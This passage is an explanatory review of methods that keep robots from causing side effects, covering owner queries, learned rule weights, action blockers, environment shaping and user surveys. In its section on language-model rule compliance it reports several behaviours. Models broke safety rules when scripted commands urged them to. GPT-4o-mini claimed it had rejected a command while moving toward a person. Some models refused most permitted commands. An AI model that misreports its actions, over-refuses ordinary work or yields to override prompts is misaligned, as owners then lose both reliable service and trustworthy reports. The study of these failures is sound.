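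The robot can ask for permission, but questions about every feature would soon exhaust its owner. It therefore ignores features that no optimal plan would change, whatever the owner's answers. It chooses among the rest by minimax regret, which means it asks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. A question's regret is the number of extra steps the robot takes compared with what it would have taken after asking the best question, given what the owner actually permits. Suppose the robot knows the safe 14-step route and may ask one question about two features. It could take 10 steps over the rug, 12 through a closed door, or 11 through the door if it also moves a vase. The table shows the worst-case regret for each question.

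| The robot asks about | Worst case | Its route | Route after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and door | Rug locked, door and vase free | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Rug and vase | Rug locked, door and vase free | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Door and vase | Rug free, door locked | 14 | 10 | 4 |

The robot asks about the rug and the door, because it can lose at most one step by choosing that question. It does not need to know how likely each answer is, which is convenient with a new owner. But if the rug is an heirloom and the owner would almost certainly refuse to let the robot cross it, asking about it is wasteful, and the robot would do better to ask about the door and the vase.

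Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of a greedy method that adds features to the question step by step, especially when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. This was guaranteed, because the method minimises worst-case regret. The more informative result is that its average regret was also lower when the answers were random, unless the owner was almost certain to permit or refuse everything.

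### Finding out whether any route is permitted

If no route is known to be safe, the robot has nothing to improve on. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) let the robot ask about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted route or establishes that none exists. Suppose both routes to the goal lead through a closed door. Behind the door, one route crosses the rug and dirties it, and the other requires moving the vase. The robot estimates a 50% probability that the owner will permit opening the door, and a 60% probability each for dirtying the rug and moving the vase.

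It might seem best to begin with the rug, where a yes is more likely, but this takes 2.24 questions on average. Beginning with the door takes

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

The owner refuses half the time, and the robot can then stop after one question. Otherwise it asks about the rug, and needs to ask about the vase only if the owner locks the rug.

The robot finds this order by treating the problem as two set-cover problems, in which it has to hit every group in a list with as few items as possible. Refusals rule out the task once they hit every route, that is, {door, rug} and {door, vase}. Permissions open a route once they hit every bottleneck, meaning a smallest set of features that would close all routes if the owner locked them. The bottlenecks here are {door} and {rug, vase}. If p(f) is the probability that feature f is free, its score is

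p(f) × (share of bottlenecks containing f) + (1 − p(f)) × (share of routes containing f).

The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the rug and the vase score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the door.

This score can lead the robot to ask questions in a poor order when the task is probably impossible. If the owner would permit the door with a probability of 90% but the rug and the vase with only 10% each, the door has the highest score, so the robot asks about it first and needs 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the rug and then the vase takes 2.09, because the owner usually refuses both, which shows that the task is impossible. A slower method, which estimates how many questions would remain after each answer, gets this case right. In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, both methods needed nearly as few questions as the best possible sequence, which took about 41 seconds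 per question to compute in the largest rooms.

Neither study involved real owners, and both assume the robot can predict all the consequences of its actions. It must predict that pushing a box over a rug leaves dirt, and asks only whether the owner minds. A robot with no feature for the rug would never ask about it. Zhang and colleagues also treat the answers as independent, so an owner who has just refused permission for one rug may have to refuse again for the next.

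### Rules with a price

A locked feature stays locked however much time the robot would save by changing it, but many rules are less strict. A factory manager may want robots to keep out of a busy aisle unless the detour would double delivery times. *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns how much delay a user will accept to keep each rule.

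Users draw roads, speed limits and areas to avoid on a map. The system gives every rule k a weight w_k in units of time and computes the cost of a route P as

C(P) = t(P) + Σ w_k n_k(P),

where t(P) is the travel time and n_k(P) is the number of route segments to which the rule applies. The weight is positive for a violation and negative for using a road as intended. At first the weights are so high that the robot obeys every rule it can. The system then repeatedly shows the user the current route and an alternative, with the duration of each and the rules it breaks.

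Suppose the current route takes 90 seconds and the alternative takes 60 but crosses one segment of an area to avoid. Choosing the alternative shows that the user gives that rule a weight of at most 30 seconds, while rejecting it shows that the weight is at least 30. The system doesn't need to find the exact weight, because many different weights lead to the same routes. To learn quickly, it asks about the delivery for which the alternative would save the most time. Users never have to state a weight themselves, but as with any weighted sum, nothing limits the total delay.

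In the user study, 31 people, most of them from an engineering faculty, each drew between 10 and 38 rules for a simulated factory and then made up to 20 choices between routes. All but one accepted at least one alternative, and on average they accepted one in 44% of the rounds. For 62% of the deliveries they saw, they at some point preferred an alternative to the route that followed their rules. The deliveries initially took 1.81 times as long as they would have without rules, and 1.55 times as long after the choices.

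The weights start at their maximum, so learning can only relax the rules, and shorter times alone do not show that people got what they wanted. People's choices are better evidence, since they could see which rules each route broke. But none of them had to work among the robots, so they may have been more willing than a factory worker to give up a rule that protects pedestrians. They also rated their success at specifying the robot's behaviour about the same throughout, at 7.5 to 7.9 out of 10.

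Almost half the participants wanted to change their rules during the learning phase, but the system did not allow it. They had apparently not foreseen how their rules would combine, and choosing between two routes is a clumsy way to correct a badly drawn rule. Some were frustrated because they disliked both routes. Others rejected a route that broke a minor and a major rule together, although they would have accepted breaking the minor one alone. Four people gave answers that no set of weights could explain. Wilde and colleagues suggest showing the robot's behaviour while people are still drawing the rules, so that they can fix a bad rule before the system starts to learn its weight.

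### Blocking an action or penalising it

The methods described so far suit robots that plan with a model. A robot that learns by trial and error does the damage before it gets the penalty, unless somebody blocks the action first. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) compared blocking with penalties in an early experiment with software agents that learned to play Atari games.

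The researchers defined one catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher replaced its action with a safe one and gave it a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and took over as the "blocker" for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. Agents in the comparison group received penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked.

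With blocking, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. Agents that were only penalised caused far fewer but never stopped completely, even in Pong, where the penalty was larger than anything they could gain. The blocked agents also learned faster and scored higher. Since they received penalties too, the experiment shows that adding blocking to penalties helps, but it doesn't show whether blocking works without them.

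The penalised agents kept failing because of catastrophic forgetting. Once an agent avoids a bad action, it gets no more examples of the penalty, and later training can overwrite what it learned. In a Pong agent that had mastered the game, the probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When Saunders and colleagues switched off further learning, the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per game, and they fell to zero when it also stopped choosing actions at random. A household robot that stores its owner's answers and retrains on all of them should be less prone to forgetting, because the old penalties stay in its data.

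Blocking worked less well in Road Runner, where the agent can die in many ways. An early blocker seemed reliable until the agent learned, after 16 million frames, that it could score more points by waiting in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The blocker did not recognise this unfamiliar position as dangerous. An automatic blocker can therefore fail long after its owner has stopped watching. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training data, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight.

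Training a program to block catastrophic actions can also take a lot of work. Saunders and colleagues (2018) report that labelling the frames for Space Invaders took 4 hours, compared with an estimated 125 hours to supervise the whole training. But the labelling was quick because a new agent attempts catastrophes all the time. They calculate that if the agent in Pong had already avoided most catastrophes, a person would have had to watch for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples.

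Later work has moved from games to real robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method that treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward, and another that stores the person's corrections for the robot to learn from. Its own system trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person can still take over if that agent fails.

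### Rules in plain language

Many people would find it easiest to tell the robot what not to do, but a robot that has learned to carry out instructions may handle "not" badly. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) introduces a simulated test with ten scenarios in which a robot must complete a task while obeying an instruction about what to avoid. Adding a few trained layers to three existing robot models improved their compliance. In *ExecVLA*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to represent the goal of an instruction separately from the way the user wants the robot to reach it. The model followed constraints on how to reach the goal much more reliably, both in simulation and on a real robot.

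A language model can also choose the robot's actions in response to spoken commands, with the rules written into the model's instructions. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) measured how well four models obeyed five such rules for a humanoid robot. For example, the robot had to limit its speed to 30% when a person was within a metre and stop when the person was within half a metre. Each model went through five sessions of 100 scripted commands, some of which urged it to ignore a rule. The researchers then repeated the sessions, showing the model only the last 20 messages and a summary of earlier ones. They ran both versions first in text alone and then with a simulated robot. The table gives the number of violations per 500 commands.

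| Model | Text, full history | Text, shortened history | Simulated robot, full history | Simulated robot, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 | 34 | 29 |
| qwen3:8b | 156 | 51 | 180 | 65 |

These are small models, and much stronger ones existed by the end of 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to what the best models would do. The differences between models still matter to a buyer, who may not know which model runs the robot. A robot's own account of its behaviour may also be wrong. In one case, GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected a command while moving the robot at half speed towards a person 60 cm away.

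A model can also have few violations because it is too cautious. In each session, the robot should have carried out 17 commands at reduced speed. With the full history, Gemini did so for fewer than two of them on average and usually refused to move. A larger version of qwen avoided every violation in simulation by refusing 62% of commands outright. Long conversations made some of these problems worse. For instance, GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing to move for up to eight commands after the camera came back on, as if it were still off.

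Bajrami and colleagues conclude that separate software should enforce any rule with a clear trigger. Speed is another reason to do this, since the three commercial models typically took four to six seconds per command when given the full history. The language model could then handle rules that are hard to program, such as not handing over a tool blade-first, but the study did not test any of these. A compromise is to have a language model translate the owner's sentence into a formal rule that the planner cannot break, although a bad translation would still produce the wrong rule. Bajrami and colleagues cite a system of this kind, SELP, which reached 95.2% safety in simulated drone navigation, compared with 37.6% for GPT-4 without the enforced rules.

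The owner may also have left out a rule. The robot in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) selects the rules that apply to a task before it plans. An inspector program then looks for missing rules. If it finds any, it has the robot plan again and adds them to the list for later tasks. Such a program may recognise common hazards, but it can't detect that a particular owner minds dirt on a particular rug.

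### When a rule gets in the way of the task

Sometimes the robot cannot do what one person asks without breaking another person's rule. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a set of test tasks for robots in hazardous conditions, distinguishes goals that a robot can reach safely by taking precautions from goals that it should refuse because they themselves violate a safety constraint. In household conflicts, the robot can often do something close to the request instead of refusing.

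Lee and colleagues asked 162 people online to judge such workarounds. In one of their six stories, a user asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else is painting the counter and has told the robot not to use it. The workaround is to put them on the table. Across all the stories, people judged the robot's behaviour appropriate in 24.6% of responses when it did nothing and gave no explanation. The figure was 47.5% when it found a workaround and named the type of conflict, 67.9% when it gave the reason for the conflict, and 76.5% when it also explained its choice of workaround. Nobody online saw a workaround without an explanation, or an explanation for doing nothing, so it is unclear how much of the first increase came from the workaround itself.

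The explanation mattered less than what the robot had done. People judged only 11% of the workarounds in the grocery story inappropriate. The figure was 65% for a story in which the robot could not walk the dogs, so it opened the back door to let them out. People worried about burglars and about the dogs getting lost. In another story, the robot could not go outside to pick flowers for the dining room, so it took them from a vase in the living room. In 52% of responses, people called this inappropriate, partly because the user would now have to pick replacements.

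In both stories, the robot got around an obstacle by causing a new side effect. It could avoid this by checking its workaround as strictly as it checked its original plan. If it treated the back door and the living-room flowers as off-limits by default, it would have to ask before touching either.

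## Rearranging the surroundings

Instead of restricting the robot, an owner can change the room, for instance by rolling up the rug. The robot then has nothing to learn and no new rule to follow. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, describe a procedure for choosing such a change. (In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024), the same term means engineering the environment in which a robot trains.)

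Environment shaping can help where feedback and forbidden areas fail. It works even if the robot's model doesn't include the type of floor. In a room with wall-to-wall carpet, the owner can lay a protective runner along the robot's path. Shaping can also prevent damage that builds up over many actions. For example, an owner can put stepping stones where a mower would otherwise wear a bare track into the lawn.

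### Choosing a change

The robot and its user share a map of the room. The user lists the changes they would accept, such as covering the rug, or moving a table and removing the rug at the same time. The robot's start and goal stay fixed, so no change alters the task. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. The robot plans its task and shows the user some sample trajectories.
2. The user estimates how much damage the robot will do, and stops if the amount is tolerable.
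3. The user scores every change on the list and picks the one with the highest score. If doing nothing scores highest, the search ends.
4. The robot plans again with that change on the map. If it can still finish its task within its slack, it shows the user new trajectories. Otherwise the user rejects the change.
5. The user crosses the change off the list and goes back to step 2.

At the end of the search, the user adopts the arrangement that causes the least damage, which may be the original one. The user can test arrangements on the map, so nothing in the room has to be moved until the search is over. If the robot cannot show its plans, the user has to move things first and then watch what the robot does.

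The score of a change ω is

U(ω) = [R_N(π, E) − R_N(π, E_ω)] − C(ω),

where R_N(π, E) is the total penalty for the robot's current policy π in room E, E_ω is the room after the change, and C(ω) is the cost of making it. The score is therefore the reduction in damage minus the cost. The user calculates it as if the robot would keep its old route, and finds out only in step 4 whether that is true.

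The search is limited by the robot's slack δ_A, which caps the delay, and the user's threshold δ_D, which caps the damage. The robot measures delay against its best performance in the original room, so a change that makes every route longer still counts as a delay. If the rug's owner sets δ_D at 10, the penalty for the straight route, that route is already acceptable and the search ends before anything is moved.

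The user tries each change on the original room, not on top of the previous change. If a vase and a rug are both in the robot's way, the list must therefore include moving the vase and covering the rug as one combined change. Otherwise the search will fix only one of the two problems.

### Scoring the changes in the rug room

In the box-pushing simulations of Saisubramanian and colleagues, removing a rug has a cost of 0.4 for each unit of floor the rug covers, and covering it or blocking access to it has a cost of 0.2 per unit. The table applies these costs to the 6-unit rug. The figures for the blocked rug are based on the assumption that the user counts the damage as zero because the box can no longer reach the rug.

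| Change | Cost | Penalty left | Score | Route after replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the room alone | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 steps |
| Remove the rug | 2.4 | 0 | 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 | 10 steps |
| Cover the rug | 1.2 | 0 | 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 | 10 steps |
| Block access to the rug | 1.2 | 0 | 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 | 14 steps |

Covering the rug and blocking the way with a barrier have the same score because the formula leaves out the robot's delay. The two differ once the robot replans. With a slack of 0, the 14-step detour is too long, so the user rejects the barrier and covers the rug. With a slack of 4, either change is acceptable.

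The effort of a change and the penalty for a side effect must be in the same units, so the user has to compare the effort of laying a sheet with the dirt it prevents, but a rough estimate is often enough. For example, covering the rug is better than doing nothing unless the effort is rated above 10, over eight times the figure in the table.

The user can also spread the effort of a lasting change over many runs. Suppose that fitting a cover takes effort worth 12. This is too much for a single delivery, but over 20 deliveries it comes to 0.6 each, which leaves a score of 9.4 per delivery. Picking toys up off the floor has to be repeated before every run, so the effort per delivery doesn't fall.

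### What the procedure guarantees

Saisubramanian and colleagues define four properties of a change. The examples assume a slack of 0 and a threshold of 0.

| Property | Definition | Example in the rug room |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | The robot can finish its task within its slack, and the damage is no greater than before. | A sheet covers only the first half of the rug, which leaves a penalty of 5. |
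| Proper | The change is admissible, and the remaining damage is within the user's threshold. | The owner moves the rug to a corner away from the route. |
| Robust | The damage stays within the threshold whichever policy the robot follows within its slack. | A sheet covers the whole rug. |
| Policy-preserving | The robot's original policy stays the same. | The owner removes the rug, and the robot still goes straight. |

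The algorithm guarantees an admissible result. It discards every change that would exceed the slack, and it starts with the original room as the best arrangement so far, replacing it only with one that does less damage. (This requires returning the best arrangement at the end, as the 2022 version does. The pseudocode from 2021 returns the last one it accepted for testing.)

The search cannot guarantee a proper result, because every change on the list may reduce the damage too little or cost more than the damage it prevents. If covering the rug costs 11, for example, the score is −1, so the rug is left uncovered and gets dirty, even though the owner's threshold is 0.

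The 2021 proof assumes that the user knows the robot's exact policy. A user who has seen only a few trajectories may overlook some of the damage. In the simulations, the robot slides to the right on 10% of its moves. If the user moves the rug just to the right of the route, where the box passes beside it for two steps, the box slides onto the rug in about 19% of runs. A user who watches two runs has a 66% chance of seeing no such accident. The chance falls to 35% with five runs and 1.5% with twenty.

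Policy-preserving changes avoid some of this uncertainty. A change preserves the policy if it affects only features the robot doesn't use in planning. The robot then solves the same problem as before and reaches the same policy, provided it always breaks ties the same way. The robot needs no slack, and the user can rely on what they have already seen of its route. For example, if the robot has no feature for floor type, the owner can remove the rug without changing the route.

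It can be hard to tell in advance whether a change will preserve the policy, because this depends on the robot's model. A real sheet might also affect the robot in ways the simulation leaves out. One owner interviewed for *Interventions and Expectations of Robot Vacuum Cleaner Users Towards Interior Components* (Zengin, 2026) replaced a thin, gel-based carpet because it bunched up while the robot vacuum was running. A loose cover could also bunch up under a box.

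The score doesn't include robustness, so the user has to consider it separately. Covering only the two units of rug on the robot's route would have a cost of 0.4 and a score of 9.6, which is higher than the score for covering the whole rug. But if somebody leaves a chair on the strip, a robot with enough slack will push the box over the bare rug beside it. Covering the whole rug adds 0.8 to the cost but protects the rug when the route changes like this.

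### How many changes a user has to test

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the procedure on box-pushing problems with rugs and vases, where the user could choose from 24 changes to the environment. They set both the slack and the threshold to 0. After at most five sample trajectories, the procedure found a policy-preserving change that prevented all the damage, whether avoidable or unavoidable.

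They also tested a shortcut for long lists. It compares the changes in pairs, and if two would produce similar rooms, it drops the more burdensome one. The shortcut kept three diverse changes, which prevented about as much damage as the full list. The table shows how many changes the user had to test where the damage was avoidable.

| Trajectories seen before each change | Full list | Three diverse changes |
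|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 |
| 100 | 6 | 3 |

The number probably rises because more trajectories reveal more of the robot's rare slips, and some changes that looked sufficient turn out not to be. The user still never had to test more than six of the 24. Choosing the highest-scoring changes first saved more work than the shortcut did.

The shortcut of using only four diverse changes worked less well in the driving simulation, which had potholes instead of puddles. Driving fast through a pothole carried a penalty of 2 if it was shallow and 5 if it was deep. The road authority could fill potholes for 2 each, or lower the speed limit in a zone for 0.5 per pothole. With a slack of 25% of the best travel cost, the full list of changes prevented all damage once the authority had seen ten trajectories. With the four diverse changes, damage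 fell as the authority saw more trajectories but never reached zero.

The shortcut may have dropped changes that the authority needed, because it compares changes by their cost and how similar their results look, but not by how much damage they prevent. In the rug room, it might treat a half-covered rug and a fully covered one as similar, and keep the half cover because it costs less. The robot would then still dirty the other half.

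In the driving simulation, the researchers also varied the slack from 0% to 25% of the best travel cost and the threshold from 0% to 25% of the original damage. Raising the slack reduced the damage more than raising the threshold did. A slack of 15% was enough to reduce the damage considerably when the threshold was at least 15%. With a slack of 25%, the car did no damage at any threshold.

The costs help explain why slack mattered so much, even though filling a pothole does not delay the car. For one car, filling a shallow pothole costs 2 and prevents a penalty of 2, so the authority gains nothing. Lowering the speed limit scores 1.5, but it slows the car on every square of the zone, and that delay is not allowed without slack.

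For several identical robots, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein add up the reductions in damage and subtract the cost of the change once. If ten cars drive through the same deep pothole, filling it scores 50 − 2 = 48. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest lowering the speed limit on quiet roads and filling the potholes on busy ones. Their formula does not quite support this advice, because lowering the limit scores 49.5 for the same ten cars and beats filling the pothole however many cars use the road. The authority would fill the pothole only if the lower limit delayed some car beyond its slack. The score would also have to include the delay to each car to give a sensible choice on a busy road.

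The procedure still worked with many cars. In simulations with 10 to 300 cars, each with its own start and destination, shaping reduced the total damage substantially as the number grew. With 300 cars, searching the full list took 752 seconds on average, and the shortcut took 491. With 100 cars or fewer, the shortcut saved hardly any time.

In all these experiments, a program simulated the user and had access to the correct penalties. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein leave to future work whether people would agree that the change the algorithm selects is best.

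### Programs that redesign spaces for robots

Warehouse operators have a strong reason to automate this work, because the position of a shelf affects hundreds of robots. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that moves one shelf at a time. It uses how often robots visit each shelf to predict the traffic through each square of the floor, then scores the layout by the load on the busiest square and the average trip length. The program keeps moves that improve the score. It sometimes also keeps a move that worsens the score, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre layout.

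In a simulated warehouse with 240 shelves, the original layout could handle about 175 robots before they jammed, and the new layouts 300 to 350. The program took 19 minutes on one processor core, while earlier methods took up to 25 hours on a 64-core machine because they simulated the traffic for every layout they considered.

This program improves the robots' work but does not account for damage. A related program could limit side effects by multiplying the predicted traffic on each square by the penalty for damage there, and then moving fragile things to squares with little traffic. The result would depend heavily on how the program scored layouts. When Luo and colleagues scored them only by trip length, without congestion, the program packed the popular shelves into a dense central band, and the robots jammed in all 100 test runs.

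Gao, Fadini and colleagues (2026) make safety their explicit aim in *Differentiable Environment-Trajectory Co-Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Navigation*. One part of their program plans efficient routes for several robots, and another moves the obstacles to make collisions less likely. The two parts take turns, much like the robot and the user in environment shaping. But the program also calculates how the best routes would change if an obstacle moved slightly, whereas that user assumes the robot's route will stay the same. In simulations based on warehouses and city traffic, the new layouts made the robots safer and more efficient. Calculating the route changes requires a mathematical model of how the robots move and plan, which the owner of a household robot is unlikely to have.

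Companies are also adapting whole buildings. Quirke (2026) reports in *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots* that Schindler, a lift manufacturer, changed a Swiss hospital so that robots could move laundry, food, equipment and waste more easily. In South Korea, Hyundai Engineering & Construction has proposed an apartment complex with lifts and automatic doors that robots can operate, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Pathways Integrated from the Initial Complex Design*.

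Certification of buildings has also begun, but it concerns how well robots can work in them. UL Solutions' *Robot Friendly Building* describes how a Hyundai Motor building in Seoul was assessed on wireless communication, network management and navigation. The published criteria do not mention damage to the building or its contents. A South Korean government project, described in Asia Business Daily's *Comfortable Coexistence for Humans and Robots... Government Advances Building Technologies*, plans further standards, which could cover such damage.

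### The costs of changing a home

People at home usually make such changes without a program or a score. In *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021) studied 24 Danish households with robot vacuums or mowers. One household designed special feet for its speakers so that the robot would not scratch them. All 13 households with a mower had changed their gardens at least a little, for example by sinking the trampoline into the ground or building a fence to keep the mower out of a lake. Most of the changes helped the robot do its job, and only a few protected something from the robot.

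Some changes require skills that an owner may lack. Among the 16 robot-vacuum owners in Turkey interviewed for Zengin's study, one hired a carpenter to fit a bed with new legs, and another raised a bed on stacks of wooden coasters. The algorithm does not model differences in skill and assumes that the user can make every change on the list. Someone must also write the list beforehand, so the algorithm cannot suggest the coasters to an owner who has not thought of them.

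Temporary changes take less skill, but the owner has to remember them. A Danish household forgot to clear the lawn, and the mower destroyed a towel. Another owner never ran their robot vacuum while away from home, in case they had left something on the floor. A robot that needs such preparation saves its owner less work than one that can start on its own.

A change that suits one task can interfere with another. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the robot repeats the same task and that any other robots in the area are the same kind. They acknowledge that a permanent change may cause new side effects when the robot switches tasks, and that even a temporary one may hinder a different robot. One of Zengin's interviewees had a vacuum that turned in circles on dark carpets. In that home, a dark sheet that protects the rug from the box could stop the vacuum from cleaning there.

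The procedure also assumes that the user can undo a change that does not help. Another of Zengin's interviewees broke out the bathroom threshold so that the vacuum could get in, and only later learned that shops sell small ramps for this. A ramp would have been the better first attempt because the owner could have removed it.

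## What users are willing to do and which tools they prefer

Feedback, forbidden areas and changes to a room all require a person willing to do some work for the robot. In 2021, Sandhya Saisubramanian, Shannon Roberts and Shlomo Zilberstein published a survey on this, *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems*. Oregon State University lists it in the Late-Breaking Work track of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, so it is best read as an early result.

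### The 2021 survey

The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and checked their English and familiarity with AI systems. They then invited 300 of them, choosing only people over 30 because earlier research suggested that this age group is less likely to game a survey. They discarded incomplete responses and any that took less than a minute.

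One case was a household robot that sprays water on the wall while it cleans the floor. The other was a self-driving car that jolts its passengers by driving fast through potholes and braking hard at stop signs. The table gives the results from Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's paper on environment shaping.

| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.7% | 87.8% (bumps), 57.2% (hard braking) |
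| Average tolerance score (1–5), with 95% confidence interval | 3.06 ± 0.20 | 3.17 ± 0.17 |
| Gave a tolerance score of 3 or more | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| Trust in the system is unaffected | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Trust may suffer if the side effects do not lessen over time | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| Would make the proposed change | 74.5% (protective sheet) | 92.5% (pothole sensor) |
| Would pay for it, among those willing to make it | 64.4% ($10) | 62.0% ($50) |

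In the slides *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian reports 183 valid responses for each case, but the analysis in the environment-shaping paper uses 180. The right base for the tolerance and trust percentages is 180, because they all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 180 and not out of 183.

Most respondents would tolerate each side effect, but severity mattered. At least 55 of the 180 people who judged the car would tolerate the bumps but not the hard braking. Some people would also tolerate a side effect without being content with it. For the household robot, 138 people would tolerate the splashes, but only 119 gave a tolerance score of 3 or more, so at least 19 of the 138 gave a score of 1 or 2. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that people generally tolerate side effects that are not severe but want to reduce them as much as possible.

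People's scores also varied widely. The confidence interval for the household robot implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, close to the 1.4 that would result if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the five scores. A single tolerance threshold would therefore be wrong for many owners, which is a good reason to let each owner set the slack and the acceptable amount of damage.

Tolerance may also depend on whether people think side effects can be avoided. In their survey of the research, Saisubramanian and colleagues note that users may accept a system as it is once they recognise that its side effects are unavoidable. The reverse also seems plausible. An owner who has put up with a wet wall for months may lose patience on learning that a cheap sheet would have protected it.

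### Why trust depended on improvement

About half the respondents in each case said that side effects did not affect their trust in the system's abilities. Most of the others said that their trust might suffer if nobody reduced the side effects over time. This is understandable, because the owner can attribute one splash on the wall to an oversight by the designers, but after twenty knows that the robot does not learn from such mistakes and has to expect it to repeat the next one too.

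The available answers may have exaggerated this pattern. According to Saisubramanian, low trust meant that the respondent did not trust the system to be capable, medium trust meant that their trust would fall if the system did not adapt, and high trust meant that side effects made no difference. Anyone who had reservations but did not distrust the system had to choose the answer about adaptation, whatever their reasons. If everyone picked one of the three answers, about 13% distrusted the household robot and 7% distrusted the car.

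The slides and the paper also describe the survey's middle answer differently. In the slides, the system itself has to adapt, while in the paper the side effects only have to lessen. A protective sheet meets only the paper's condition, since it keeps the wall dry but the robot sprays as before. An owner who lays one may be satisfied with the result and still not trust the robot in another room. The survey measured how much people expected to trust an imagined system, so it cannot show whether using any of the tools restores trust.

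### What help people offered

Saisubramanian also reports that survey respondents were willing to help the system by giving feedback, specifying regions where it can operate safely, or rearranging the environment, and calls feedback the simplest form of interaction with the system. The slides give no percentages for feedback or safe regions, and do not make clear whether the respondents or the researcher considered feedback the simplest.

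The survey shows what users are willing to do, but not which tools they prefer. They may not prefer the simplest one. For example, answering a question about the rug takes less effort than covering it, but an owner may still prefer to cover it because the robot will probably ask more than one question.

Specifying a safe region differs slightly from forbidding an area, because marking the bare floor as safe protects every rug in the house, including those in rooms nobody has marked yet. People might readily agree to this in a survey and then find that marking all the safe floor takes much longer than outlining one rug.

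The figures on rearranging the environment are more precise, but only those for the household robot are really about that. The proposed change for the robot was to put a protective sheet on the surface, while for the car it was to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the speed. The sensor changes the car rather than the road, so the 92.5% who would install it are not evidence that people will alter their surroundings. They may have welcomed a device that does the work for them.

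Considerably fewer people were willing to use these tools if they had to pay for them. Combining the two percentages for the household robot shows that about 48% of all respondents would both lay the sheet and pay $10 for it if the manufacturer did not supply it. The corresponding figure for the $50 sensor is 57%. If people would do what they said, including a sheet with the robot could raise the share of owners who would use one from about half to three quarters.

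Saisubramanian and colleagues cite the survey in their 2022 paper as evidence that users are generally willing to make minor changes to the environment. The survey supports this for laying a sheet, but not for moving a trampoline, hiring a carpenter, or doing work that an owner has to repeat before every run, such as picking up toys.

Respondents were also generally willing to accept a limited loss of performance, such as a longer route. They were more positive about this for the car, which Saisubramanian suggests is because people themselves take longer routes to avoid bumpy roads. A household robot that takes a longer route around a rug might look merely inefficient to someone who does not know why.

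These answers support allowing some slack but do not show how much. The factory study by Wilde and colleagues gives a rough indication, because its participants chose between routes with stated durations. After their choices, deliveries still took 55% longer than they would have without rules. That is far more than the 15% slack in the side-effect simulations, though nobody in the study had to wait for a delivery.

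### How far to trust the answers

With 180 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would lay the sheet runs from about 68% to 81%, so chance has only a modest effect on these results. The selection of respondents matters more. The survey excluded everyone aged 30 or under, and 120 of the 300 people invited either did not respond or were left out of the analysis. In the extreme case that none of those 120 would lay a sheet, the share among all 300 would be 45%.

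People who earn money through online tasks may also be more comfortable with new technology than most. According to UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, over three in five Americans either ruled out a ride in a driverless car or thought they were unlikely to take one, while tech-aware and educated groups showed strong interest in adopting them. Some respondents in the 2021 survey may therefore have said how they would feel about bumps in a driverless car even though they would never ride in one.

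Real rides can change people's minds in both directions. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) analyses the attitudes of 161 people before and after a test ride in a self-driving shuttle. Poor comfort made their attitudes significantly worse. But people with long commutes or high incomes, who tended to be cautious about the shuttle's comfort beforehand, became significantly more positive after a successful ride. Attitudes to a shuttle may not predict what people are willing to tolerate in a private car, but the result is a reason to doubt that 57% of people would still tolerate hard braking after a week of it.

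The household case has a similar weakness. Respondents imagined a wet wall, which dries, and a sheet that they did not have to buy, fit or look at every day. An owner whose robot stains an heirloom carpet has more reason to act, but may also be less willing to keep the robot. The survey is good evidence that people do not reject the idea of helping, but it does not reliably show how many would do it.

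### What owners do at home

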